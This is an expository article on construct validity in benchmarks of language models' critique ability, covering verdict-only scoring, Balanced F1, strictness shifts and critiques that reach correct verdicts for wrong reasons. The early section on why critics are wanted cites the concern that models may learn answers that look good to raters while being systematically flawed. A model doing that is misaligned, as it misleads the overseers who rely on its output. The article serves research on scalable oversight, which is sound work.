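# Construct Validity Problems in Benchmarks of Critique Ability

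## What critique benchmarks claim to measure

A critique benchmark is a standardised test of how well a language model finds and explains faults in a piece of work. The work may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a computer program, a summary or a medical note, and often another model wrote it. The model under test, called the critic, reads the work and writes a critique. A scoring rule turns many critiques into one number, which researchers report as the model's critique ability. This interpretation depends on the benchmark's construct validity, a term from psychology for the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended ability.

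### Why people want critics

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. The method can be no better than the raters. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call this a fundamental limit in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and they trained critic models to reduce it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, had written in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that when raters miss things, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

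Checking AI output is already hard on modest tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. With computer code, volume is also a problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check. Trębacz reported in a talk of the same title that OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request (a proposed change to its code).

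A critic is meant to help an overseer, a person (or a weaker model standing in for one) who has to judge work without being able to check all of it. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a critic's help. Saunders and colleagues state that this approach assumes judging a critique is easier than judging the work. Their example is that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one.

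Under that assumption, most of a critique's value comes from content the overseer can check. An overseer who is told only that a program is wrong still has to check the whole program.

### The parts of a critique

A full critique has four parts: a verdict on whether the work is correct, the location of any fault, an explanation of why it is a fault, and a correction. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that requires all four. The critic must go through a solution step by step, describe the nature and cause of any error, stop at the first faulty step and give its number, declare the solution correct or incorrect, and then write a corrected version that keeps the sound steps before the error.

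A problem from the *RealCritic* appendix illustrates these parts. The task is to find the probability that three tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than two heads. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, one has no heads (TTT) and three have one head (HTT, THT, TTH), so the answer is 4/8, or 1/2. A solution by Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct, a mathematics model from Alibaba, correctly starts from the eight outcomes but then states that "fewer than two heads" covers zero, one or exactly two heads. It therefore adds the three outcomes with two heads (HHT, HTH, THH), gets 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and answers 7/8. Each count is right, and 7/8 is the probability of fewer than three heads, but the solution is wrong in the one sentence that decides which outcomes to count.

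Here are four short critiques of that solution, constructed for illustration; no model wrote them.

| | Text of the critique | Verdict | Location | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Incorrect. The error is in the list of cases to count. Fewer than two means zero or one, so the three outcomes with exactly two heads do not belong. That leaves 1 + 3 = 4 outcomes out of 8, or 1/2." | right | right | right | right |
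| B | "Incorrect. The error is in the count for one head. HTT and TTH are the same result in reverse, so there are two such outcomes, not three. The total is 6 and the answer is 6/8." | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| C | "Incorrect. The answer should be 1/2." | right | none | none | final answer only |
| D | "Correct. There are eight outcomes, the solution counts seven of them without a slip, and 7/8 follows." | wrong | none | none | none |

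A scoring rule based on the verdict alone gives A, B and C the same full mark. An overseer would get very different things from them. Anyone can confirm A in a few seconds by rereading the question. B points to a step that was right all along, and whoever follows it arrives at a new wrong answer. C is true, but the overseer can confirm it only by solving the problem, which is the labour the critic was supposed to save. C also leaves open whether the critic examined the solution's reasoning at all or simply did the sum itself and compared answers. (C isn't worthless. For a program that only has to throw out wrong answers, it does as well as A.)

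How much a critique can contain also depends on the work being critiqued. A far smaller model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, answered the same coin question with 1/6 and almost no working, so a critic has hardly any steps to search for the error. For that reason, Tang and colleagues preferred wrong solutions from stronger models for their test. Longer work may contain several faults, so a critique can be accurate about one and still miss others. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which has people critique machine-written video captions, requires critiques to be complete as well as accurate, and to say how to fix each fault.

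The verdict is not a fully reliable stand-in for the other three parts, because the four don't always rise and fall together. Saunders and colleagues trained models both to say whether an answer had flaws and to state a flaw in words. They found no clear trend of the second skill catching up with the first as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

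Critique B gives the right verdict with a wrong explanation, but a model can also find the right location and still misjudge whether a text contains an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes and found that their main failing was a bias towards reporting an error. In the pairs that models failed in this way on one of its datasets, they still pointed to the truly erroneous sentence about 70% of the time on average.

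Some newer benchmarks therefore score the parts separately. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives models flawed questions, some with images, and scores whether a model notices the flaw, how precisely it diagnoses it and how well it responds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 40.2% of the flaws and averaged 1.66 out of 2 for diagnosis. These figures are consistent with the benchmark's combined score only if the diagnosis average covers just the flaws the model noticed, which would mean that it missed most flaws but explained well the ones it caught. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on faulty requests for recommendations, also has a separate scale from 0 to 2 for stating the cause of the fault, and a model that never detected the fault automatically gets 0.

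### Constructs and kinds of validity

The name of a critique benchmark usually covers more than any one part of the benchmark measures. Tang and colleagues describe critique ability as the capability to provide detailed analysis, constructive feedback and suggestions for refinement. Nobody can observe that capability directly, so people infer it from critiques.

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main new idea was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Critique ability fits this definition if we replace people with models.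 According to Cronbach and Meehl, construct validity is at issue whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines.

Their worked example also applies to critique benchmarks. Suppose that scores on some test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no defence if X is used only to predict sweating. Once somebody says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered. X might measure academic ambition, for instance, if ambitious students sweat over exams. More evidence can decide between the two. X also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety explanation. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible,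 which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Similarly, a critique benchmark might measure skill at solving the problems, and a high score alone doesn't rule that out.

Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends building such networks for language models but acknowledges that this is hard for something as complex as reasoning. A network for critique ability looks a little easier to build. One would expect a good critic to give reasons that experts confirm, to help an overseer more than a poor critic does, and to differ at least somewhat from other models that solve the same problems equally well.

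Three narrower kinds of evidence contribute to the overall judgement. For content validity, Cronbach and Meehl ask whether the test items are a fair sample of everything the tester is interested in. For a critique benchmark, that means the errors that occur in work people want checked. A test made up of arithmetic slips would miss the misreading in the coin solution. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, asks whether an AI test covers the construct or "only an easily measurable subset" of it.

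Discriminant validity is evidence that a score differs from measures of other abilities. For a critique benchmark, the obvious comparison is a plain exam in the same subject. If the two rank models identically, the rankings provide no evidence that the benchmark measures anything the exam misses, though the two could still measure distinct abilities that happen to improve together.

Predictive validity is evidence that a score forecasts a later outcome that matters. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Likewise, nobody needs a model's verdict on a coin problem whose answer is already known. The outcome a critique benchmark needs to predict is how well the model's critiques help an overseer.

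Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined these kinds into one judgement and argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. This is the tradition's most useful point for critique benchmarks, because it shifts the question from whether a benchmark is good to which claims its scores support. A set of verdicts may fully justify the claim that a model tells right solutions from wrong ones 80% of the time, but the claim that the model is good at critique also needs evidence about the other three parts.

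### The two classic failures

Messick names two main threats to construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out an important part of the construct. A benchmark that scores only verdicts omits location, explanation and correction, so critique B gets full marks.

The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct raises or lowers the score. A student who already knows the passage in a reading test scores higher than their reading ability warrants. Similarly, a critic that has seen the coin problem before and remembers that the answer is 1/2 can produce critique C without reading the solution. Scores can also be too low. A history test written in difficult prose lowers the scores of weak readers who know their history, and a critique benchmark with a fussy output format may lower the score of a critic that found the fault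 but misnumbered the step.

Messick acknowledges that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power", the broader goal that American mathematics teachers had set. The same dispute arises over solving ability in critique benchmarks. Someone who can solve the coin problem is better placed to check another person's attempt, so some overlap is legitimate. It is harder to decide how much of a score can come from solving ability before "critique ability" becomes the wrong name for what the benchmark measures.

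*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that benchmark labels can mislead in this way. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other, so the two labels barely distinguished the benchmarks. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or merely because it reasons badly.

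Across Desai and colleagues' reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format also predicted agreement between two rankings, about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The study did not look at critics specifically, and its ability benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. Desai and colleagues also warn that they did not separate out general ability, which may raise a model's scores on every benchmark. Still, in the BBQ case, as with critique C, two quite different abilities could explain a right or wrong response.

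### How often benchmark makers justify the link

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of current practice. It started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened out the plainly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

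Of the 445 articles, 53.4% offered some justification for the validity of their benchmark, but it was enough to suggest that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is worrying because sampling error can be large. For example, the part of *RealCritic* drawn from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 190 items. At an accuracy of 40%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly seven points either way, so a gap of three or four points between two critics there could easily be luck.

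Both percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gives no separate figures for critique benchmarks.

The survey's recommendations still fit critique benchmarks closely. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks targeted an ability made up of several smaller ones, and they advise measuring each component separately. A critique would then need four scores. The most common scoring method in the survey was exact matching against a stored answer, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part and 40.7% used alone. Exact matching can easily grade a verdict, and it can grade a location if the steps are numbered, but it cannot grade an explanation.

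## How critiques are scored by their verdicts

Exact matching lets a computer grade verdicts without anyone reading the critiques. Researchers based the first broad tests of critique ability on exact matching in 2023 and 2024. Two of those tests, made by separate teams, are both named CriticBench.

### The two CriticBenches

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) define critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". To test it, they took questions with known answers from three datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people into common misconceptions). Google's PaLM-2 models of several sizes answered every question 64 or 100 times, producing 780,000 answers. A program labelled an answer correct if its number matched the key, its code passed the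 supplied tests, or it picked the right option.

The team sampled one right and one wrong answer per question and model from this pool. They favoured wrong answers that would be hard to catch, such as code that passed most of its tests or the most common mistake on a question. They also preferred questions on which the models' answers were split between the right answer and a wrong one. About 3,000 items remained.

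The critic under test receives the question, the answer and a few worked examples, then writes an analysis followed by a verdict. In one example, Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. PaLM-2 counted the price of both packs and got 75 cents a razor. As the critic, the same model then wrote that the second pack was free, so each razor cost 25 cents, and judged the answer incorrect. This critique is good because anyone can check it against the question.

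Luo and colleagues score only the critic's final judgement and disregard its analysis, so the critic would have earned the same point if it had blamed the multiplication of two packs by four razors, which was correct. Their definition is about identifying flaws, but they check only whether the critic says there is one.

Benchmarks that score critiques by their verdicts treat the verdict as a proxy for the analysis, because earlier studies had found that a model's written reasoning and its final answer tend to be right together. But those studies had models solve problems, where a wrong derivation seldom produces the right number. A verdict has only two possible values, so a critic that guesses will be right about half the time on a balanced set. Testing whether the proxy holds requires reading the reasons, as later audits did. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), for example, scores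 findings by the stated reason because a flag for the wrong reason is easy to obtain.

The second CriticBench, styled *CRITICBENCH*, is broader. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) drew questions from 15 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithms, and had eight models answer them, producing 3,800 items. They labelled the answers by matching them against the key, had GPT-4 look for mistakes in the labels (including right answers with wrong reasoning), and settled disagreements by hand. Critics also had to correct the answers, but Lin and colleagues scored the corrections separately, and the critique score depends only on verdicts.

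In one set-up, the prompt asked only for a verdict, so the model wrote no critique. GPT-3.5 scored 69.9 this way and 51.4 when it had to write an analysis first. The results list both scores under "Critiquing".

### Graded feedback and numbered steps

Two later benchmarks scored more of the critique. In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that neither CriticBench tested any critique text. In their benchmark, which covers nine kinds of task, critics write feedback on an answer and score the answer's quality. GPT-4 then grades the feedback from 1 to 10 against a reference critique, which GPT-4-turbo drafted and human experts revised. The reference counts as an 8. The quality scores are evaluated by how well they agree with human ratings.

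Measuring critics by the quality of their feedback can rank them differently than measuring how well their scores agree with human scores. Claude-instant-1 wrote better feedback than GPT-3.5-turbo (5.88 against 5.21), but the quality scores it gave agreed less well with human scores (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.51).

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests more than the verdict without grading any prose. It uses 3,400 mathematical solutions split into numbered steps, and human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each. A critic must output that step's number, or −1 if every step is correct. Only the first error counts, because later steps may follow validly from a false premise, which makes it debatable whether they are wrong.

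One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then states that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. This error is in the third step, and since the numbering starts at 0, the correct output is 2. Flawed solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, depending on the source of the problem, so a critic is much less likely to guess the step correctly than the verdict. ProcessBench still doesn't grade the explanation, so a critic could answer 2 while believing that the error was in the subtraction.

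### Accuracy and Balanced F1

Suppose a test has S sound items and F flawed ones. Let a be the acceptance rate on sound work, the share of sound items that the critic approves, and r the rejection rate on flawed work, the share of flawed items that it rejects. (Many papers call these TPR and TNR.) The two usual summaries are:

accuracy = (a × S + r × F) / (S + F)

Balanced F1 = 2 × a × r / (a + r)

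Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it stays close to the lower one. Zheng and colleagues chose it so that a critic could not do well by objecting to everything or by missing errors. In ProcessBench, a flawed item counts towards r only if the critic names the right step.

On a test with 70 sound and 30 flawed items, a critic that approves everything has a = 100% and r = 0%. Its accuracy is 70%, and its Balanced F1 is 0. A second critic approves 49 of the sound items and rejects 21 of the flawed ones, so both rates are 70%. Its accuracy is also 70%, but its Balanced F1 is 70 instead of 0. Accuracy can't distinguish a critic with some skill from one that never objects. For the same reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a checker accepts actual errors.

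Lin and colleagues use the name F1 for a different measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the critic's objections that are right) and recall (the share of flawed items it objects to). This measure gives no credit for approving sound work. In their set, 51.63% of the answers are wrong, so a critic that rejected everything would have a precision of 51.63%, a recall of 100% and a score of about 68. Of the 15 models they tested with worked examples in the prompt, 14 scored lower than that, and GPT-4 scored 86.0.

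### How strictness moves the score

Balanced F1 deals with critics that always give the same verdict, but not with milder differences in strictness, meaning a critic's general readiness to object. A change in strictness changes verdict scores even if the critic understands the work no better.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements, makes this precise. In this account, a critic forms some degree of suspicion about each item and objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. The critic's sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound items lie on the scale of suspicion. Its criterion is the position of the threshold, or in the words of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), "how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before it rejects". Sensitivity, usually written d′, equals z(r) − z(1 − a), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal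 curve.

Three hypothetical critics take the test with 70 sound and 30 flawed items. All have a sensitivity of about 1.0 and differ only in their thresholds.

| Critic | Sound items approved | Flawed items rejected | Accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75% | 55 |
| Middling | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 70 |
| Strict | 28 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 55% | 55 |

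The lenient critic scores best on accuracy because most of the items are sound. The moderate critic leads by 15 points on balanced F1, even though it is no better at telling sound work from flawed work.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-13b, a small open model, called 22% of the answers wrong when asked for only a verdict, and 4.8% when asked to analyse them first. Its score fell from 41.0 to 11.8. These figures imply that nearly 70% of its objections were right in both runs, but that it raised far fewer in the second.

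*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open-weight models on judging ProcessBench solutions, sometimes after an exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a different solution. The request was worded identically with and without the earlier exchange. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, the earlier repair lowered the rate of false objections to correct solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. Compared with no earlier exchange, it shifted the threshold towards leniency in all 15 combinations. Thirteen of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but no change in sensitivity did.

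That doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed fixed, because the test for it was half as precise and most of the estimates showed a slight increase. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had also screened out two models whose verdicts didn't respond to framing, and one of these showed the opposite effect. Still, the effect on a score could be large. With the main wording, Ministral-3-14B objected to 69.1% of sound solutions at baseline and 62.6% after the earlier repair, while its rejection rate on flawed work fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. Based on verdicts alone, its Balanced F1 would rise from about 47 to 54, which would look like better critique on a leaderboard.

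A line in the prompt can have a similar effect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, compared the standard ProcessBench prompt with one that told the critic to be more critical. On the school-mathematics problems, the share of flawed solutions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B rejected rose from 17.9% to 22.2%, while the share of sound ones it approved fell from 96.4% to 76.7%. Its Balanced F1 rose from 30.2 to 34.5, but its accuracy must have fallen from about 56% to about 48%, since that part of the benchmark has 207 flawed and 193 sound items.

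The two measures disagree because of how the harmonic mean weighs the rates. For small changes, a one-point gain in the lower rate raises the mean as much as a gain of (higher rate ÷ lower rate)² points in the higher one, or about 29 points at this model's starting rates. Few people who use a critic would knowingly accept that trade.

Zhou and colleagues also changed strictness by altering the model's internal activity. They computed the average difference between that activity just before the model caught an error and just before it missed one, then added the difference while the model checked new solutions. On Qwen3-8B, the best setting cut missed errors by 33.3%. A vector built the opposite way, from sound solutions, cut false objections by 56.5%. When either vector was applied to every solution, it lowered one error rate but raised the other. This is weaker evidence that strictness can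 change without insight, because the explanations changed too. In one printed case, the steered model redoes a sum that it had earlier accepted.

By default, many models accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models, none above 14 billion parameters, as judges of other models' answers. For the three best, 60 to 65% of errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. The rates at which such a judge misses wrong answers and objects to right ones depend on how many of the answers are wrong. If a quarter were wrong, a judge with 89.5% accuracy and this pattern of errors would miss about 26% of the wrong answers and object to about 5% of the right ones. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, reports a larger imbalance, with three wrongful acceptances for every wrongful rejection.

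Some models lean the other way. Ministral's 69% of false objections is an extreme case, and the bias towards reporting errors in medical notes is another. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), some frontier models were strict and others permissive, even where their overall scores were similar.

Better judges also seem less affected by instructions about how strict to be. When Laddha and colleagues told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's changed by about 0.1 points. Their judges had the reference answer, however, which leaves less room for strictness to affect the verdict than when a critic has to find the error unaided.

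### The case for scoring verdicts

In their limitations section, Lin and colleagues defend scoring critiques by their verdicts. A finer score would need principles for what a good critique contains, and these differ between tasks. For example, a grading scheme for code reviews would not suit arithmetic. People's priorities may also change, and Lin and colleagues think it idealistic to try to list every principle once and for all. A verdict means the same thing in every domain, so one metric can cover all 15 datasets.

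Explanations also need a human or a model to grade them. Reliable human annotation is expensive. GPT-4 has errors and biases of its own, and nobody can use its grades to evaluate GPT-4 itself as a critic. Once the labels exist, verdicts can be scored without either kind of grader, and anyone can reproduce the scores. Lin and colleagues also argue that in reasoning tasks the most important part of critique is judging whether the reasoning or its result contains an error. They still call for subtler measures that don't depend on costly annotation.

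CriticEval illustrates the concern about using models as graders. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, GPT-4 gave the marks, and GPT-4-turbo came first. However, Lan and colleagues found that GPT-4's marks agreed closely with human judgements when it had the revised references, and much less well without them. ProcessBench weakens the claim that only verdicts are easy to score, since matching a step number is also easy. But its labels took a lot of work to produce. Each solution needed three to five annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed.

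For a program that filters answers, error detection matters most, but an overseer also has to decide whether to believe the critic.

A verdict score is therefore good evidence of how well the critic separates sound work from flawed work on similar items with the same prompt. Someone choosing a filter can weigh the two measured rates by how much harm a missed error and a false alarm would do, which a single combined score doesn't allow. Luo and colleagues tried such a filter on school mathematics. They sampled 64 answers to each question, had the same model discard those it judged incorrect, and took a majority vote among the rest. No one graded the model's explanations. PaLM-2's accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%.

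A judge that has the reference answer can sort correct answers from incorrect ones without writing a critique. With the standard prompt, the best single judge in SLMJury was Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 89.55% with replies of at most ten tokens, which left little room for anything but the verdict. When it could first reason for up to 8,192 tokens, it scored 87.17%.

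## Correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons

A critic that objects to a flawed piece of work reaches the right verdict even if its objection is wrong. Suppose a solution has eight steps and one contains an error. A critic that blames a random step will always be right that the solution is incorrect, but it will name the faulty step only one time in eight.

A critic that guesses by rejecting every solution scores poorly on balanced F1, because it also rejects the sound ones. Few real critics guess all the time, though, and one that finds some errors and guesses about the rest is much harder to detect.

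### How guesses enter the score

A correct verdict either has adequate reasons behind it or doesn't, so verdict accuracy is a sum of two parts, each a share of all the items:

verdict accuracy = supported correct verdicts + unsupported correct verdicts

A verdict-only benchmark reports the total and gives no hint of the split.

A simple calculation shows how much the split can vary. Suppose that a critic really finds the error in a share k of the flawed items. On the other flawed items it sees nothing definite, but it still objects with probability g and blames something that isn't wrong. Its rejection rate on flawed work is then

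r = k + (1 − k) × g

and the unsupported share of its rejections is (1 − k) × g / r. Here are three hypothetical critics that each find the error in half of the flawed items:

| Chance of objecting without having found the error | Rejection rate on flawed work | Unsupported share of those rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 9% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 47% |

All three critics are equally good at finding errors. The third has by far the best rejection rate, but nearly half of its correct rejections would direct an overseer to the wrong place. Its balanced F1 would drop if it rejected sound work just as readily, although the second critic could still score respectably with a third of its rejections unsupported.

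*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often models' correct answers came with bad reasoning in two kinds of task. On 500 mathematics problems, where the final answer could be almost anything, this happened very rarely. In the other task, models chose the better of two chatbot answers, for which people had already recorded their own choices and reasons. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.24% of those by a small model trained to judge answers.

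In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The weaker answer attributed the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's poor leadership. The model correctly preferred the other answer, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the one it chose had a better structure. The human reviewer had rejected the weaker answer because its history was wrong.

These rates depend on an automatic comparison in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how closely each critique, including its own, matched the human one. Wang and colleagues checked this method on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with the labels 80% to 94% of the time, depending on how they computed the match. When Gemini judged the critiques without seeing the human ones, agreement fell to 73%. The much cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed with the labels only 27% of the time.

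### What people found when they read the critiques

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das et al., 2024) reported early on that open models used as error detectors often gave wrong reasoning even when their verdicts were right. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks, such as writing a mathematics word problem that meets a list of requirements. Experts recorded whether each response contained an error and explained any they found. The researchers tested 12 models on the benchmark and read a selection of their explanations. Correct verdicts were easy to reach by luck, since about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 81% of Llama 2's contained an error.

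Tang and colleagues measured how often critiques reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons in CriticBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique one attempted solution to each of 100 mathematics problems from the benchmark, using the benchmark's own code and prompts. Graduate students in science and engineering then read each critique alongside the reference solution and rated the critique's quality as high or low.

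| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

CriticBench would report the 81.3% of verdicts that were correct. Of these, 32% (26.0 ÷ 81.3) came with a low-quality critique, so only 55.3% of all verdicts were both correct and supported by the critique.

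The students applied a different quality test to each combination of solution and verdict. When the critic correctly rejected a solution, its critique was low quality if it failed to identify the true error. Critique B of the coin solution would fail this test because it blames a correct count, and critique C would fail because it only supplies the right answer. When the critic correctly approved a solution, its critique was low quality if it still claimed that some step was wrong.

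Critiques with wrong verdicts faced a far weaker test, failing only if their analysis contradicted the verdict. Critique D would count as high quality because it calls the flawed coin solution correct and, consistent with that verdict, finds no error in it. The 14.6% in the table is therefore not evidence that critics often reason well and then pick the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues, who compared critiques with human ones regardless of the verdict, found that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

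The figures for correct verdicts are more informative, but they come from a small sample. The percentages in the table fit 123 critiques (68, 18, 32 and 5), although the description of the audit mentions 100 problems. If there were 123 critiques, 100 reached a correct verdict, and 32 of those were low quality. Sampling error alone would then put the true share of low-quality critiques among correct verdicts between about 24% and 42%. The audit also covers only one critic, and Tang and colleagues give no figure for agreement among the students.

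The paper's introduction says that the benchmark misclassified about 30% of low-quality critiques as high-quality. According to the paper's own table, that figure should be 86% (26.0 ÷ 30.1), because most of the low-quality critiques had a correct verdict. The 30% matches the share of all critiques that the students rated low quality.

### Marking the verdict and the reasons together

An audit of this kind happens once, after the fact, whereas *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into a benchmark. Its verification part, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training assessed each proof in writing and marked the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument, and any earlier recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix. ProcessBench annotations stop at the first error. Kong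 and colleagues didn't want to stop there because model-written proofs often contain a minor error before the fatal one.

One proof in the set tries to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It derives that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and so be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. They also marked a harmless mix-up over a sign convention four steps earlier. A critic that rejected the proof because of the sign would reach the right verdict but miss the reason the proof fails.

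Kong and colleagues report two scores for each critic. The first uses only the verdict. For the second, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critique with the experts' annotation and gives one of four marks. On a proof with a fatal error, they work roughly like this:

| Mark | Critique of a fatally flawed proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the fatal error and every earlier error, with no serious false objections |
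| 0.75 | Finds the fatal error, but misses an earlier one or adds a few minor false objections |
| 0.5 | Rejects the proof, but misses the fatal error or buries it in false objections |
| 0 | Approves the proof |

The critic that complained only about the sign would get 0.5. Human experts checked the grading model's decisions and agreed with them 96.7% of the time. The model is itself a poor critic of these proofs, but grading is much easier because it is given the experts' answer.

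Under the second score, the average rejection rate on flawed work across 11 models fell by 12.3 points and the average Balanced F1 by 9.0 points. The rejection rate of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) fell from 73.3 to 55.1.

That is a loss of about a quarter, but the share of the model's correct rejections with poor reasons could be anywhere from zero to about half. Its average mark per correct rejection was about 0.75. It would get this average if every critique found the fatal error and missed a smaller one, or if half of the critiques were perfect and the other half deserved only 0.5. The next setting down, GPT-5.5-high, averaged 0.73, so at least 9% and at most about 55% of its correct rejections got the lowest passing mark.

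The second score is also generous. It gives half a mark for a rejection made for entirely wrong reasons, and full marks for approving a valid proof, whatever the critic writes about it. Acceptance rates for valid proofs therefore barely differ between the two scores.

The models' rankings changed much less than their scores. On verdicts alone, the two GPT-5.5 settings tie for first place with a Balanced F1 of 76.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is third with 74.1. On the second score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GPT-5.5-xhigh by 65.1 to 64.9, a difference too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.8 moves from last place to ninth. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.94, though some of this agreement is automatic because both scores include the verdict. On this benchmark, verdict scores alone are nearly as good for choosing between models, but they overstate how far a critique can be trusted.

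The models that rejected the most flawed proofs also tended to lose the largest fraction of their rejection score. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the flawed proofs and lost 2.9 points, or 8% of its score. GPT-5.5-high rejected 73.8% and lost 20.2 points, or 27%. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the rejection rate and the fraction lost is about 0.86. The calculation with the three hypothetical critics predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because models that reject more flawed proofs have presumably caught some subtler errors, which are harder to explain.

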